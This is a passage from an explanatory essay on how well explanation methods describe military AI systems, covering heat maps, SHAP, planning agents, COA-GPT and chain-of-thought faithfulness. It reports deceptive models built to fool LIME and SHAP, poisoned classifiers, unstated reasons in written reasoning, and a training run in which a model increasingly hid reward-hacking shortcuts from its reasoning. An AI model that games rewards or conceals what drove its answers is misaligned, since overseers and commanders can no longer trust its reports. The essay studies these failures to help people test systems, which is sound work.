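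Experienced people can also watch recordings of how an agent fights. Brazilian fighter pilots did this for Dantas and colleagues and recognised mutual support and coordinated manoeuvres from their own training. Their approval is some evidence that the agent wasn't exploiting an obvious fault in the simulator. But reviewers who look for familiar tactics will tend to reject good new ideas along with exploits. For example, several professional Go players would probably have rejected AlphaGo's move 37.

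## What explanations of detection and scoring models show

Rival simulators, human opponents and live trials test what a model recommends. An officer judging a label or target score may also ask why the model produced it. Engineers commonly answer in one of four ways that don't require rebuilding the network: a heat map over the image, an estimate of how much each piece of evidence contributed, a counterfactual, or a set of similar past cases. All four describe the model but are easy to mistake for descriptions of the target.

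### Heat maps

A heat map colours the parts of an image that most affected the score for a label. On a satellite picture of the farmhouse, the commander might see red over an antenna on the roof and no colour over the fields.

Software can produce the colours in several ways. The simplest method calculates how much the score $F$ would change if each pixel $x_i$ became very slightly brighter:

$$M_i = \left|\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

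Another method, occlusion, covers one square of the image at a time with grey and records how far the score falls. If the score drops from 0.9 to 0.3 when the square hides the antenna, the heat map shows that square in deep red. Grad-CAM, a popular method, takes the coarse maps that a late layer of the network produces, weights each one by its influence on the score, and adds them up. Because the maps are coarse, the highlights are usually smooth blobs.

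A heat map shows which part of an image the network responded to, but not which feature in that part. If a roof is marked red, the network could have been responding to an antenna, its shadow or the colour of the tiles.

### LIME, SHAP and a worked example

A heat map is one kind of feature attribution, which gives each input a share of the credit for an output. When the inputs are named facts rather than pixels, the commander sees a bar chart, where one bar might read "antenna, +0.45".

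LIME and SHAP are the best-known methods for making such charts. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) explains that both make many altered copies of a case, run the model on each copy, and fit a simple weighted sum to the results. The weights in that sum are the explanation. LIME uses a rule of thumb to give more influence to copies that resemble the original. SHAP sets each copy's influence so that the weights in the sum approximate Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players.

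A small example shows how Shapley values work. A model scores buildings as possible headquarters from two pieces of evidence:

| Evidence | Score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.1 |
| Antenna alone | 0.4 |
| Vehicles alone | 0.3 |
| Both | 0.9 |

The farmhouse has both the antenna and the vehicles, so its score is 0.8 higher than it would be with neither. The method divides the 0.8 between them by adding the evidence in every possible order and averaging what each piece contributes. If the antenna comes first, it adds 0.3 and the vehicles then add 0.5. If the vehicles come first, they add 0.2 and the antenna then adds 0.6.

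$$\text{antenna} = \frac{0.3 + 0.6}{2} = 0.45 \qquad \text{vehicles} = \frac{0.5 + 0.2}{2} = 0.35$$

The two shares add up to 0.8. Twenty pieces of evidence would give more than a million combinations to score, so SHAP usually scores only a sample of them. It must also fill in missing evidence, usually with a value taken from other cases.

The bar chart does not show how the antenna and the vehicles interact in this model. The antenna alone adds 0.3 and the vehicles alone add 0.2, which leaves 0.3 that appears only when both are present. The method splits this remainder equally between them. A different model, with no such interaction, could score the farmhouse 0.1 with neither feature, 0.55 with the antenna alone, 0.45 with the vehicles alone and 0.9 with both, and its bar chart would be identical. But if the system nominates any building that scores above 0.5, and the vehicles turn out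 to be tractors, the farmhouse drops to 0.4 and off the list in the first model, while in the second it scores 0.55 and stays on. *GRANITE* (2026) lists interactions and correlations between features among the reasons why attribution methods disagree.

### Counterfactuals and similar cases

A counterfactual describes a change that would alter the output, such as "without this antenna the score falls to 0.3, below the threshold". Software finds it by trying changes until the score crosses the threshold. This is probably the most useful of the four for a commander, because it gives her something to check. If drone footage shows that the antenna is a washing-line pole, the nomination fails.

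The statement that the farmhouse would have scored below the threshold without the antenna is true of the model, as long as somebody actually ran the altered case. But it covers only that one change. Removing the vehicles would also have taken the farmhouse below the threshold, and an officer who read only about the antenna wouldn't know to check them. Images add another difficulty, because software that removes an antenna has to fill in the space it leaves, and the network may react to whatever was added.

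The fourth approach shows earlier cases that resemble the new one, such as three confirmed headquarters with similar antennas and a clinic that the model scored low. Matt Turek, who led DARPA's explainable AI programme, describes a version for chest X-rays in *Explainable AI (XAI)*. The system, built by Rutgers University and GE Healthcare, picks the examples most likely to teach a user why the algorithm decided as it did. In a user study, radiologists were better at predicting the algorithm's answer than at predicting whether the patient had a collapsed lung. An analyst could likewise become very good at predicting what a model will call a headquarters without getting better at recognising one.

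Similar cases also leave open which resemblance mattered. The three headquarters may share an antenna, a long driveway and the same afternoon light.

### What the antenna's 0.45 leaves out

Even an exact attribution would leave the commander without three facts she needs.

An explanation that a site scored highly because it has an antenna and vehicles outside doesn't show whose antenna it is. The model would give a field hospital with the same features the same score for the same reasons. The explanation also doesn't show how old the picture is, and the score is the same whether the picture is ten minutes or ten days old.

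She also needs to know whether the link between antennas and headquarters would hold if the enemy changed his habits. Perhaps most headquarters in the training pictures had antennas because analysts had found them by intercepting their radio traffic. A headquarters that relies on buried cables and motorcycle couriers would then score 0.3, and an enemy who took down his antennas could lower every score without moving any officers. The attribution correctly shows that the antenna raised the score, even though having an antenna doesn't make a building a headquarters.

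A person can look up the hospital and the date of the picture. Establishing whether the link is causal is harder and requires either knowledge of how the enemy operates or new data from places where the enemy operates differently.

### Do heat maps depend on the model?

All of this assumes that the explanation describes the model correctly. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) used a simple test to show that some heat maps don't. The researchers replaced the weights of trained image networks with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input, until nothing the networks had learned was left. A heat map that depends on what the network learned should change completely.

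Maps from the plain gradient and Grad-CAM changed when the model's weights were randomized. Maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM stayed almost the same even when every weight was random. In maps from two other methods, including the widely used Integrated Gradients, the positive and negative values were scrambled, but a person could still make out the bird in the picture.

The researchers also trained networks on images with shuffled labels. These networks memorised more than 95 percent of their training images but did no better than chance on new ones. On a handwritten zero, Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of the digit, even though the network had not learned to recognise zeros.

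Adebayo and colleagues compared the failed maps with the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines and needs no training. The two looked very similar. This matters because a neat outline of a tank would persuade an officer that the network had recognised the tank.

Later work has made these results less clear-cut. *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (2020) ran the weight test on chest X-rays, and both methods that had failed in 2018 passed. It counted a method as passing if randomising the weights changed its map at least as much as switching to a different patient's X-ray would. *Playing the network backward* (2026) leaves out one common measure of similarity because other researchers had shown that such scores can stay deceptively high when traces of the input image remain after the randomisation. Some methods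 may therefore have failed partly because of how the testers compared the maps.

Passing also proves little. A method that turned the weights into meaningless speckle would pass easily, since new weights would produce new speckle.

In a more demanding test, the tester hides the pixels the map ranks highest and checks whether the score falls faster than when random pixels are hidden. But *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) points out that the result depends on the tester's choices, such as how large a patch to hide, what to replace it with, and whether to track the score for the network's own answer or the correct one. It also cites an older benchmark in which the network was retrained after the top-ranked pixels were removed, and several methods did about as well as a random ranking.

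Many image models are now transformers, which cut a picture into patches and let information pass between distant patches. Most of the older evidence comes from convolutional networks, which build up from small neighbourhoods of pixels. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 explanation methods on eight networks of both kinds, and found that rankings from convolutional networks did not carry over reliably to transformers. The Grad-CAM family scored best on most networks at placing its highlights inside a box drawn around the object, but a stricter check against the object's exact outline showed that much of this success came from the box test being too easy. Attention rollout gave very stable highlights, but in the wrong place.

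*Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) reports that larger networks don't consistently produce explanations that highlight the relevant object more accurately. Highlighting the object is also a doubtful goal, because a method that always highlights the tank would score perfectly even if the detector were responding to track marks in the sand.

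An army therefore has to test a published heat-map method on its own detector rather than assume it works there. It has to repeat the test when a supplier delivers a new network design.

### When methods disagree

An engineer who distrusts one explanation can run a second method on the same case, but the two explanations often differ. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used such methods at work, and 21 said they had often met conflicting explanations. The researchers also measured agreement with a rank correlation, which is 1 if two methods put the features in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. LIME and SHAP scored 0.90 on images divided into large segments, while Integrated Gradients and a smoothed version of the gradient scored 0.001 on single pixels.

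Researchers showed practitioners conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86 percent of the responses, practitioners either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or said they had no answer.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) partly defends these methods, arguing that many of them calculate different things and so don't contradict each other. The gradient measures how the score would change if the antenna were slightly larger, and a Shapley value measures how much the antenna adds compared with none. The antenna could therefore matter a great deal by the Shapley value and not at all by the gradient. The paper advises engineers to confirm, before they report a disagreement, that both methods explain the same output against the same baseline and have used enough samples. This is good advice for a laboratory, but a staff officer who sees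 two bar charts with different top entries still won't know which one applies to her question.

Explanations can also differ when the models behave alike. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compared models built from decision trees with models that add up weighted inputs. SHAP and LIME gave the two kinds systematically different attributions even where their predictions were identical. Both explanations may be correct, since the models reach their answers differently. But two suppliers' systems could then nominate the same farmhouse, one mainly for its antenna and the other mainly for its vehicles, and neither chart would be good evidence of what distinguishes a headquarters from a farm.

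### Models built to deceive

Slack and colleagues showed in 2019 how a dishonest developer could deliberately mislead an officer who relies on explanations from LIME or SHAP. These methods test a model on altered copies of a case, which often look unlike real data. For example, a copy might describe a building with nine vehicles and no road. The researchers trained a small program to recognise such copies, then built a model that used one rule for real cases and another for anything the program flagged as altered. On criminal-justice records, the model judged real defendants purely by race but used an irrelevant feature for the flagged cases, so the explanations could make it look harmless.

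Later papers have found the same weakness. *Rule of Thumb* (2026) rebuilt deceptive models for credit scoring and criminal justice and ran ten experiments. With one exception, LIME and SHAP ranked the hidden feature as the most important in no more than 5 percent of cases. The paper's own method, designed to avoid the problem, identified the feature correctly. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025) describes a simpler trick, in which a vendor makes a protected characteristic look less important by changing how the data encode it, for instance by sorting exact values into bands.

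A commander is unlikely to face this deception herself, but the lawyers and testers who approve a system for her might. A supplier whose model relied heavily on the ethnic make-up of a district would have a strong reason to hide it. Reviewers who had only the supplier's bar charts couldn't detect the deception. They would have a better chance if they could test the model itself on real cases that were closely matched except for the district.

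### When attributions do no better than guessing

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a limit on attribution methods that have two properties. The methods are *complete*, meaning that the shares add up to the difference between the score and its average over a baseline, as the 0.45 and 0.35 did. They are also *linear*, meaning that if a model adds up separate effects, each feature's share depends only on its own effect. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

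Completeness sounds reassuring, but it causes the trouble. Imagine two models that score a building only by the number of vehicles outside:

| Vehicles | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 12 | 0.95 | 0.85 |

Model B has learned to treat a very full yard as a probable market. Both models score a building at 0.90 with ten vehicles in the yard and 0.10 with the yard empty, so both explanations give the vehicles a share of +0.80. An officer can't tell from that figure whether two more vehicles would make the building look more like a headquarters or less.

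The theorem generalises this. An officer wants to know whether more of some feature would raise or lower the score, and has only the attribution to go on. Let $a$ be her chance of being right when the true answer is "raise" and $b$ her chance when it is "lower", each taken for the least favourable model. Then

$$a + b \le 1$$

Tossing a coin gives $0.5 + 0.5 = 1$, so no way of reading the attribution is guaranteed to beat a coin toss. The same limit applies to judging whether the model responds to a feature at all. The proof applies to models that can behave differently near the case than far from it, as ordinary neural networks can.

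Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments, since a worst-case guarantee might matter little for real models. They trained ten networks on each of several standard datasets, changed one feature at a time to see how each network's output changed, and compared the results with the attributions. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to guessing. On simple tables, the gradient and LIME could do better. On images, every method was about as bad as guessing, though those tests concerned single pixels, which officers don't need to know about.

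They propose deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model repeatedly to find out. For example, models A and B give different answers when there are 11 or 12 vehicles instead of ten. This method uses counterfactuals instead of attributions, and it suits a commander well as long as somebody can state the question and the altered cases are realistic.

### DARPA's programme

DARPA paid for much of the early work on making explanations useful to soldiers. It announced the Explainable AI programme in 2016 and ran it from May 2017 to 2021. Gunning and Aha write in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* that the programme aimed to make AI systems easier to understand without much loss of accuracy. Eleven teams built systems, and a twelfth studied the psychology of explanation.

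The teams worked on two kinds of problem. In one, software searches large collections of images and other data and makes recommendations to an analyst, who must decide which to report. In the other, an operator assigns tasks to an autonomous vehicle. The Naval Research Laboratory oversaw the evaluation. It planned to compare people who used a system with full explanations, partial explanations or none, and to compare that system with a standard one that couldn't produce explanations. The measures included whether users could predict what the system would do and whether they performed the task better.

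About 12,700 people took part in DARPA's studies, according to Turek, about 10,800 of them unsupervised, for example through online work platforms. Participants preferred systems that explained their decisions. But explanations improved their performance only when the task was hard enough for help to matter, and the effort of interpreting them could make performance worse. Explanations helped more when the AI was wrong, especially in unusual cases. Presumably few of the participants were military officers, so the results are only a rough guide to how explanations would work in a headquarters. Still, DARPA tested its explanations on people, which researchers in the field rarely do, as MIT Lincoln Laboratory has reported.

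Some of the clearest gains were for engineers. A technique called guided zoom checked whether a classifier was using the same kind of evidence for a new image as it had in training, and corrected the answer if not. On a test with similar types of aircraft, it raised accuracy from 87.5 to 88.9 percent, removing about one error in nine. Another tool helped people find "poisoned" classifiers, which an attacker has trained to fail when a certain mark appears in the picture. These results fit Wood's view that explanations mainly serve designers and people looking for faults.

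One of the teams, Druce, Niehaus and colleagues (2021), was less optimistic about users. In *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models*, they concluded that people form "fantastically wrong mental models" of AI which are often hard to correct, and that explanations have to be tailored closely to the situation.

### Rudin's case for interpretable models

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in a widely cited 2019 article that for high-stakes decisions, developers should stop trying to explain opaque models and build interpretable ones instead.

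Her main argument is that an explanation added to a network can't be completely faithful to it. If a simple explanation matched the network in every case, it could replace the network. If it matches in 90 percent of cases, an officer who relies on it is misled about one case in ten and can't tell which. An interpretable model doesn't have this problem, because its explanation is the same calculation that produces its output.

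The usual objection to simple models is that they are less accurate. Gunning and Aha write that there "seems to be an inherent tension" between accuracy and explainability. Their graph shows neural networks as the most accurate and least explainable models, and decision trees as the least accurate and most explainable. They call the graph "notional", meaning that it doesn't plot measurements. Rudin reprinted DARPA's graph as a fictional depiction. She argued that many different models often predict about equally well, and that when they do, at least one is likely to be simple.

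Rudin's case is strongest for tables whose columns already have a clear meaning, such as age or number of previous arrests. Her best-known example is a model that uses three short rules about age, sex and criminal record to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years. It was about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial risk score that American courts have used and whose formula is secret.

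Images are much harder, because a single pixel means nothing by itself. A rule that checks certain pixels for a gun barrel fails as soon as the tank moves a few metres. Networks succeed because they build up shapes from pixels through many layers, which also makes them opaque. Rudin's group has built networks that compare parts of a new picture with parts of training pictures and add up the similarities. On photographs of birds, these were nearly as accurate as ordinary networks. The user can see which training picture matched, but a network still determines what counts as similar. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) presents another design, meant to show what each patch of an image contributes. Its maps changed greatly under the 2018 weight test, as they should.

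For target nominations, an army could combine the two approaches. A network would label antennas and vehicles in the picture, an analyst could check each label by eye, and a short, readable rule would turn the confirmed labels into a score. The four-line table for the farmhouse is such a rule. A commander can see from the table that neither the antenna nor the vehicles would be enough alone, which the Shapley values did not show. With 20 kinds of evidence, the table would be far too long, but a points system might fit on a card.

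The readable rule could still rank a hospital first, and it might miss subtle patterns that a network would use. The resulting loss of accuracy can be measured. Suppose an opaque scorer is right about 92 buildings in 100 and the rule is right about 90, so the scorer makes eight errors and the rule makes ten. The rule still leaves fewer errors overall if staff who can follow it catch at least three more than they would with the opaque scorer, without rejecting correct nominations.

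## What explanations of planning agents and language models show

A plan is harder to explain than a building's score. A readable rule can explain the score using evidence already in the picture, but the reasons for a plan are mostly events that haven't happened yet.

Suppose a battalion has to take a town across a river with two bridges. An agent trained by reinforcement learning recommends that one company pretend to attack the northern bridge at 05:00 while the rest of the battalion hides near the southern one. The enemy's reserve drives north to meet the false attack, and at 07:00 the battalion crosses in the south. The staff had expected to attack across the northern bridge at 05:00 with the whole force.

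An officer who reads only the orders for 05:00 sees most of a battalion sitting still. Feature attribution could show that the reserve's position affected those orders, but not that the agent predicts the reserve will leave. A useful explanation has to cover the whole sequence, including the enemy's responses and what happens if the enemy ignores the false attack.

*Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues, 2022) points out that reinforcement learning agents discard the qualitative features of their training, which makes the reasons for their decisions hard to recover.

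### Splitting the expected reward

A planning agent often predicts one number for each possible action, which is the total reward it will earn by taking the action and then following its policy. Engineers can instead train a separate predictor for each part of the reward and have the agent choose the action with the highest sum:

$$Q(s,a) = Q_{\text{ground}}(s,a) + Q_{\text{losses}}(s,a) + Q_{\text{time}}(s,a)$$

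For the river plan, the commander might see this:

| Part of the reward | Wait, then cross in the south | Attack in the north at once |
|---|---|---|
| Ground gained | +60 | +50 |
| Own losses | −12 | −35 |
| Time taken | −8 | −2 |
| Total | 40 | 13 |

The agent chooses to wait mainly because it predicts fewer losses that way, despite a small penalty for the delay. Because it chooses by the sum of these figures, they explain its choice more faithfully than an attribution that engineers add afterwards. But each figure still comes from a neural network that nobody can follow.

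*Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) tested this method by asking people to judge which rewards an agent valued most in a driving game and in Pac-Man. The method improved their answers in both games. In the driving game, people who saw the split rewards with video clips did significantly better than people who saw only the clips (p = 0.014).

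Knowing that the agent wants to avoid losses doesn't tell the commander why it expects so few. The figure of −12 is an average over many simulated battles. Perhaps the reserve drives north in nine battles out of ten and the crossing then costs 5 points in losses, but in the tenth battle the reserve stays and the crossing costs 75:

$$0.9 \times 5 + 0.1 \times 75 = 12$$

If a real enemy falls for the false attack only half the time, the average cost rises to 40. With ground and time unchanged, the plan's total drops from 40 to 12, one point below the direct attack's total. The table would still describe the agent's predictions correctly, but those predictions would be wrong because the simulated enemy was too easy to fool.

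The same is true of every explanation of an agent trained in simulation, so Probasco and colleagues' warning that few tactical models have ever been adequately validated applies to the explanation as much as to the plan. The commander can protect herself by asking what probability was used to calculate the average, because her intelligence officer may know how this enemy has reacted to false attacks before.

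### Replays, critical moments and simple rules

Officers often want to know why the agent didn't do what they would have done. Software can simulate the battle twice from 05:00, once with the agent's plan and once with the staff's, and play the two recordings side by side. In one, the reserve drives away from the southern bridge, while in the other it reaches the northern bridge in time to hit the battalion as it crosses.

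*Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) examined a similar comparison. Participants gave feedback to an agent in a simple grid world and then compared its old policy with the new one. They tended to assume that their feedback had helped. They were significantly better at telling whether an update had improved the agent or made it worse when they saw demonstrations chosen to highlight the differences between the two policies. A commander who has asked for changes to a plan could easily assume that the changes improved it.

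A replay can make the staff's plan look worse than it is, though. If the software forces only the first move, the agent continues with a policy that has had little training in direct attacks, while a real staff would have prepared smoke and artillery. The staff should therefore enter their whole plan. They should also ask for the agent's worst run, because a single replay of the river plan has a 90 percent chance of showing the reserve being lured away.

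Most of a long battle is routine, so some tools pick out a few critical moments. A common measure of a moment's importance is the gap between the best and worst actions available, according to the agent's own predictions:

$$I(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

If the agent has only two options at 05:00, the gap between them is 40 − 13 = 27. While the battalion is driving down an empty road, the gap might be 1. The summary would show the commander the decision to wait, the reserve's departure and the start of the crossing, which is reasonable. But if the simulator has no mines, the agent predicts no special danger when the first tank drives onto the southern bridge, and the summary may omit that moment even though it matters most.

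The evidence for this method is also weaker. In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition*, clips of critical moments helped people understand the agent in Pac-Man but not in the driving game, and showing them with the split rewards helped no more than showing the split rewards alone. Engineers may get more from such tools when looking for faults. In *A User Study on Explainable Online Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Systems* (2023), 54 software engineers worked with a tool that shows why an agent made its decisions at important points.

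Engineers can also approximate the agent's policy with a short set of rules. They run the agent through thousands of battles, record what it did in each situation, and train a small decision tree to predict its actions. The tree for the river plan might include the rule "if the reserve is within three kilometres of the southern bridge, wait; otherwise cross". A commander can read that in seconds and predict what the agent would propose if the reserve came back.

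The tree is only an imitation, however. If it agrees with the agent on 95 percent of decisions and its mistakes are independent, the chance that it matches a whole plan of 20 decisions is

$$0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$$

Rudin would use the tree itself as the planner, provided it performs almost as well as the agent. That would remove the mismatch between the rules and the agent, but the simulator's errors would remain because the tree learned from the same battles. A readable format can also give people a false sense of understanding, so it makes sense to distinguish perceived usability from real usefulness. *Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems* did this for policies shown as trees, text and programs.

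*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (2019) explained a StarCraft II agent's actions to people through chains of cause and effect, then asked them to predict its next action. A similar explanation of the river plan would run from the false attack to the reserve's departure to the lower losses, which is closer to a military reason than a column of figures is.

### RELAX

Charles River Analytics, an American research company, is developing a system called RELAX (Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Explainability). Jeff Druce, who works on RELAX, described it in a podcast interview. *FTCN Replay* (2025), a summary of the interview in the electronic-warfare magazine JED, reports that RELAX gives different explanations to different users because a generalist and an AI specialist need different information. Users can also choose between text and graphics. For the river plan,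 a commander might read one sentence about the reserve while an engineer studied the split rewards.

Druce's team tested explanations with agents that performed well in some situations and badly in others. They asked users what drove the agents' decisions and graded the answers against the correct ones, which they already knew. Users with explanations understood the agents more accurately, used them more appropriately and trusted them more. All three results were statistically significant, but JED gives no figures for their size.

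The increase in trust is hard to interpret. People should trust an agent less in situations it handles badly, so a general rise in trust could be a sign of automation bias. The finding that people used the agent more appropriately is better evidence, because it is based on what they did.

The company's earlier work for DARPA suggests the same thing. Druce and colleagues paired people with AI helpers in a small StarCraft II game and let them decide when to use the helper. Explanations improved participants' understanding and results, and the researchers found no evidence of significant improvement without explanations. But a computer game has no separate real world that the simulator could misrepresent, so this study couldn't show whether explanations help people notice simulator errors.

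### COA-GPT

Language models can describe their plans in fluent English, so a commander might think that they have solved the problem of explanation. COA-GPT, an experimental system from the US Army Research Laboratory, shows why they haven't. Goecks and Waytowich (2024), in *COA-GPT*, describe how it drafts a course of action:

1. A fixed prompt tells the language model that it assists a military commander, and adds short excerpts from doctrine on types of attack and defence. The researchers used GPT-4-Turbo, which is now well out of date.
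2. The commander supplies the mission, a description of the terrain and a list of friendly and enemy units with their positions. One version also accepts a map image.
3. The model writes an overview, a name for the plan and one command for each friendly unit. A unit can either move to a point and fight whatever it meets, or attack a particular enemy unit.
4. The commander asks for changes in ordinary language, and the model writes a new version.
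5. After she approves the plan, the software runs it in a simulator and reports the results.

The researchers tested COA-GPT on the desert river crossing that the Army's StarCraft II agent had learned. A plan earned 10 points for each unit that crossed a bridge and each enemy unit destroyed, and lost 10 for each friendly unit lost or forced back over a bridge. On average, the best version scored 3.4 percent below a human expert. COA-GPT produced plans within seconds, while the leading reinforcement-learning agent had to train on 112,000 simulated battles.

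COA-GPT also lost more friendly units than the other methods. The researchers suggest this was because it gave each unit a single order at the start, while the human expert and the other agents could react throughout the battle. The "human feedback" that improved its plans was the same two prepared instructions every time, one of which told the aircraft to attack the enemy's aircraft. Part of the improvement therefore came from the researchers' tactical knowledge.

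Each version fought 50 test battles, but these came from only five plans, each played ten times in a game with little randomness. The results therefore give a precise score for those five plans but a much rougher idea of how good the next plan would be. The enemy was also very passive. Its ground units moved to fixed positions and fired at whatever came into range, and its aircraft flew a set patrol. It had no reserve that could be fooled by a false attack or ignore one.

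*Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process* (Gallitelli, 2025) uses COA-GPT to warn against basing plans on numbers. Gallitelli, an Italian Army major, notes that American units in Vietnam exaggerated their counts of enemy dead to please their superiors, and that the counts were a poor measure of the enemy's determination to fight on. Points for destroyed units have a similar weakness. He also cites Clausewitz's argument that neither side can predict the effects of its actions with certainty, because the other side reacts.

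None of the measurements concerned the written justification. The prompt requires the overview to explain why the plan is feasible, acceptable and suitable, so the model writes a case for every plan it proposes, including the bad ones. The overview comes first in the required format, and a language model generates text in order, so the model writes its argument that the plan is feasible before it writes any of the commands.

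For the river plan, the overview might read: "The false attack will draw the enemy reserve north, allowing the main force to cross with acceptable losses." As with Petrov's reasons, the staff can check the claim about the reserve whether or not it was why the model chose the plan. But the overview may leave out the real reason. The model may have chosen the southern bridge because an old exercise report in its input recommended it, and then written a plausible argument about the reserve. Probasco and colleagues warn that conversation in ordinary language encourages people to treat such a system like a human companion, so staff may not think to look for an omitted reason.

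### Does written reasoning reflect what drove the answer?

Newer language models write out their reasoning before they answer. Researchers call this text a chain of thought, or CoT, and it can be much longer and more candid than a justification written for the user. To test whether it is faithful, they often ask a question twice, the second time with a hint that points to a wrong answer. When the model switches to that answer, they check whether the written reasoning mentions the hint.

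Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, did this with 12 models whose weights are publicly available, using 498 multiple-choice questions and six kinds of hint. The models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times. Their reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7 percent of those cases overall, ranging from 39.7 percent for the worst model to 89.9 percent for the best. Larger models did not reliably acknowledge hints more often.

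The reasoning acknowledged the hint in 53.9 percent of cases when the hint was that an expert at Stanford favoured the answer, but in only 35.5 percent when it was that the model had given the same answer before. Both situations are common in a headquarters. A planning assistant's input may show that the general likes the southern bridge, or that the assistant recommended it yesterday, and the assistant's reasoning might mention neither.

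These percentages are rough. Young found that the model DeepSeek-R1 mentioned the hint 74.8 percent of the time, but he reports that Chen and colleagues at Anthropic put the figure at 39 percent in 2025. His hints were more explicit, which may account for part of the gap. The method of judging also matters, since a different one raised Young's overall figure from 69.7 to 82.6 percent on the same cases. An army should therefore test its own system with hints that resemble those in its own work.

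Officers may see even less than these figures suggest, because many products display only the final answer. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, searched the reasoning and the answers separately for words related to the hint. Of the 10,506 cases where a model followed the hint, 55.4 percent had such words in the reasoning but not in the answer, 32.4 percent had them in both, and 11.8 percent had them in neither. Keyword searches are crude, but a gap this large is a good reason to give staff access to the full reasoning.

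Asking a model afterwards why it chose a plan does not reliably reveal the reason. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, asked three models for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. All three almost always included Albert Einstein. The researchers then inserted a sentence into the models' reasoning that gave a reason to avoid him, and the models usually left him out. When asked why, they mostly gave unrelated reasons, such as a wish to cover more fields.

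The models disclosed some of the real reasons for their answers more often than others. When the inserted reason was hatred of humans, they disclosed it in 1 to 18 percent of cases. For milder reasons, such as the use of Einstein's name in pseudoscience, the range was 14 to 71 percent. Inserting a sentence is an artificial way to influence a model, but it meant the researchers knew what had changed the answer.

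Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that reasoning which omits a hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful, because a short text can't include everything that influenced a large network. They had models answer the same question many times. In nearly 90 percent of cases with the hint about the professor, one small model mentioned the hint at least once in 16 attempts. Extra attempts made little difference when the hint was hidden in the question's formatting. They also found that reasoning which never mentioned a hint could still carry part of its effect on the answer.

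This is a fair objection to calling all such reasoning false. It is less reassuring to a commander, who usually reads one explanation rather than 16. If the exercise report determined the choice of bridge, she needs to know that, whether leaving it out makes the explanation unfaithful or merely incomplete.

Models also produce unfaithful reasoning when nobody has planted anything in the prompt. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports that models sometimes give the same answer to two contradictory questions and support it with different arguments. A staff officer could check for this by asking whether the southern bridge is safer than the northern one, then asking the reverse in a new session. If the model answers yes both times, neither argument deserves much weight.

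A better check is to change the factor the model called decisive, as *Position* (2026) describes. If the overview depends on the reserve driving north, the staff can tell the model that the reserve has orders to stay put, then ask for a new plan. If the model still recommends the false attack, the reserve probably wasn't the real reason. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) uses a related test, in which a reader of the model's reasoning tries to predict its answer to a slightly different question. Staff should run the changed case several times, because a model that recommends the southern bridge in only 60 percent of runs on identical inputs may change its plan by chance.

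A military buyer can't simply look up how faithful a commercial model is. According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), no leading developer reports a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests. Anthropic and OpenAI publish some results but measure faithfulness differently, and Google DeepMind doesn't systematically include such results in its safety reports.

### What happened when Google's training penalised the reasoning

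Training can make a model's written reasoning less informative. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts (ways to earn a high score without doing the task properly) accidentally applied to what the model wrote in its reasoning.

According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, words associated with shortcuts became 61 percent rarer in the model's reasoning during the run, but signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26 percent more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 percent at the start to 36.4 percent by the end. If the signs in the solutions are a good guide to the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts the model took at the start, it took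 126 at the end, and the number it didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46.

This run was small and wasn't part of any production model. But in a comparable run where the penalty didn't take the reasoning into account, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start, which suggests the penalty caused the change.

A military supplier might be tempted to apply such a penalty on purpose. Officers would probably complain if a planning assistant's reasoning included the sentence "the general prefers the southern bridge, so I will recommend it". Penalising such sentences could produce an assistant that still recommends what the general prefers but leaves that reason out. Google's policy is not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning, and an army could require the same of its suppliers.

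### Reading a model's internal activations

Researchers can examine the network itself instead of relying on the text. As a language model processes each word, every layer produces a long list of numbers, called its *activations*. Researchers look for patterns in these numbers in several ways.

A *probe* is a simple formula that detects one property. To build one, researchers collect activations from many cases where they know the answer, for example cases where the model followed a hint and cases where it didn't. They then find weights $w$ and a constant $b$ that separate the two groups:

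$$\text{score} = w \cdot h + b$$

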